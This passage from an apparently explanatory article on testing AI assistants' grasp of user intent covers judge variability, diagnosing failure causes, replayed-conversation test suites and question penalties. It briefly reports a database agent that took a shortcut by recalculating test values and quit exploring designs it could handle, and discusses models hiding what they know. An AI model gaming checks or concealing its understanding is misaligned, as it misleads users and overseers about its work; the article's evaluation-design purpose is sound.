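Seed-2.0-Lite was the worst of these models at labelling but helped the most users reach their goals. Each model scored about the same on all three kinds of label, although the kinds differ in difficulty and number of options. This may be because the scores largely reflect something common to all three, such as whether a model produced labels in a usable form. Gemini 3.1 Pro also played the users and wrote the correct labels, but when tested it recovered fewer than half of those labels.

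Low labelling scores are weak evidence that a model misunderstands people. The models picked labels and wrote replies in response to separate prompts, so a model could label badly and still understand the user well enough to help.

The tie on empathy also depends on the judge. When Gong and colleagues replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge for 46 conversations, average empathy scores changed by −61 to +31 points, depending on the model and the set of profiles. They report that the rankings held up, but it is hard to be sure because each average covers only about four conversations. Ratings of whether the user had reached her goal changed by less than two points on average, which fits the finding that judges are more consistent on specific questions.

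### Finding the cause of a failure

An assistant that gets the wrong result may have misunderstood the person, forgotten something they said, planned or carried out the work badly, or understood the request but not acted on it. The cause is hard to identify from logs. Tang and colleagues' two human annotators agreed less about the cause of a failure than about anything else they labelled.

Some failures have little to do with understanding. In 56% of its conversations in *ToolTurns*, GPT-OSS wrote an answer as plain text when it should have called the tool that closes a request, so the request stayed open. In another run of the database project, the agent stopped trying new designs less than halfway through. It wrote in its reasoning log that it was leaving the program alone because of the earlier failures. A later run with a better prompt found a faster design, so the agent was capable of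 the task.

A tester can separate the causes by changing one thing at a time. *Dialogue SWE-Bench*, for example, includes a control in which the coding agent gets only the user's first message. Comparing this agent's success with that of an agent given the full conversation shows how much the user's later replies helped.

A single ambiguous request can show how a fuller plan would work. Suppose a cook tells a shopping assistant that Friday's guests can't eat gluten. Ten messages later she writes, "Order the bread for Friday." She usually buys sourdough, gluten-free bread costs twice as much, and the assistant has instructions to keep spending low. The tester runs each version below 100 times, and each version keeps the changes from the rows above it. The results are invented.

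| Version | Change | Right orders | A rise suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 40 | |
| Reminder | she repeats the remark about her guests just before the request | 55 | forgetting |
| Stated goal | she asks for "the gluten-free bread" | 80 | misreading |
| No budget | the tester removes the instruction to save money | 90 | unwillingness to act on her wish |
| Steps supplied | the tester gives the product number and delivery date | 99 | poor planning |

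Misreading would be the largest problem in this case, but the causes can't be separated exactly. A reminder also signals that the remark matters, so some of the first rise could come from correcting a misreading. The budget may also have led the model to read "the bread" as the cheap kind, so the tester should try removing the budget from the original version as well.

Three additions would make the plan stronger:

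- **Ask what she wants.** The tester puts this question to the model in a copy of the original conversation, so that it can't influence the order. If the model answers "gluten-free" there but orders sourdough in the original, it could work out her wish and didn't act on it.
- **Reverse the clue.** If the guests love sourdough, the right order changes. A model that buys gluten-free bread whenever someone mentions guests would now fail.
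- **Remove the clue.** If the cook says only that some guests have allergies, the model should ask which ones, and the simulated cook should answer.

Unwillingness is the hardest cause to establish, because a model that hides what it knows could also give a false answer about what the cook wants. For the database agent, a tester could ask in a separate session whether real users could rely on a database that recalculates test values. If the agent said no, it would be hard to blame its shortcut on a misunderstanding of what a database is for.

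### Giving every model the same conversation

The third addition raises another problem, because once the cook answers one model's question and not another's, the two models are no longer taking the same test.

DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team (2022) faced this problem in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, which used the Playhouse, a simulated set of rooms where one player gives instructions and the other carries them out. They evaluated each agent over about 2,200 five-minute sessions with people, which was slow and expensive. It was also unfair, because people tended to give weaker agents easier instructions.

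Their alternative, the Standardised Test Suite, starts from recordings of two people playing. The simulator replays a recording up to a chosen point, such as just after one player has asked the other to take a ball from a shelf. The agent then takes over the second player. Human raters watch a video of what it does and mark the first success or failure. Each agent attempts each of the suite's 160 scenarios ten times.

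Every agent therefore faces the same instruction in the same room. Rating a video is also quicker than live play, so an evaluation took less than a sixth of the human time that live play required. The suite ranked agents much as live play did, with a correlation of 0.81. The correlation with live play was 0.64 for scripted tasks scored by a program, and 0.46 for a measure of how well the agent predicted recorded human actions.

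The main drawback is that the player who gave the instruction freezes when the agent takes over, so nobody answers if the agent asks which ball the player meant. The agent also starts from a situation that a competent person created, so the suite can't test how it handles its own earlier mistakes. For example, GPT-4.1's repeated error with the striped puzzle piece would not have appeared.

The DeepMind team suggested splitting a dialogue into several one-turn scenarios, or having another trained agent play the instructor. Later tests have used both approaches. Wang and colleagues replay 300 moments from real conversations and have each model write one reply, which a model judge scores using the user's past ratings. The comparison is fair, but a model that asks a question gets no answer. *ToolTurns* gives every assistant the same opening request and has a simulated user respond to whatever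 the assistant says. The assistant can therefore get answers to its questions, but, as Gholami and colleagues acknowledge, how hard the test is depends partly on what the simulated user says.

Testers could study intent well by combining replayed and live conversation. They would replay the same conversation for each model up to the ambiguous request, then bring in a person or simulated user who has a fixed goal and can answer questions. The conversations would then diverge only because of how each model handled the request.

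### The price of a question

If the model may ask questions, the tester has to decide how many points to deduct for each one. With a 5-point deduction, a model in Bila and colleagues' building game should ask when its chance of guessing right is below 0.75. With a 10-point deduction, the threshold would be 0.5.

The penalty per question can also change which model wins. The table shows the average scores from that game recalculated at three penalty levels, using each model's recorded accuracy and number of questions.

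| Builder | Questions per session | Free | 5 points each | 10 points each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 | 315 | 225 | 135 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.75 | 285 | 166 | 47 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 185 | 184 | 182 |

GPT-5.1 ranks last when there is no penalty for asking questions and first when the penalty is 10 points. These rankings are based only on the behaviour the researchers recorded, and the models might have asked more or fewer questions if the penalty had been different.

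A rubric can also penalize extra turns indirectly, through its weights. The rubric in *ToolTurns* gives a weight of 0.20 to efficiency, which includes using few turns, and 0.10 to adaptability, which includes handling requests with missing details. With these weights, GPT-5.4-mini leads Claude Opus 4.8 by 0.817 to 0.809. If the two weights were swapped, Claude would lead by 0.839 to 0.827.

No single penalty for asking a question suits every person and situation. A cook with her hands in the dough may resent a question that she would gladly answer while planning next week's menu. Testers can report accuracy and the number of questions separately, so that readers can choose their own penalty.
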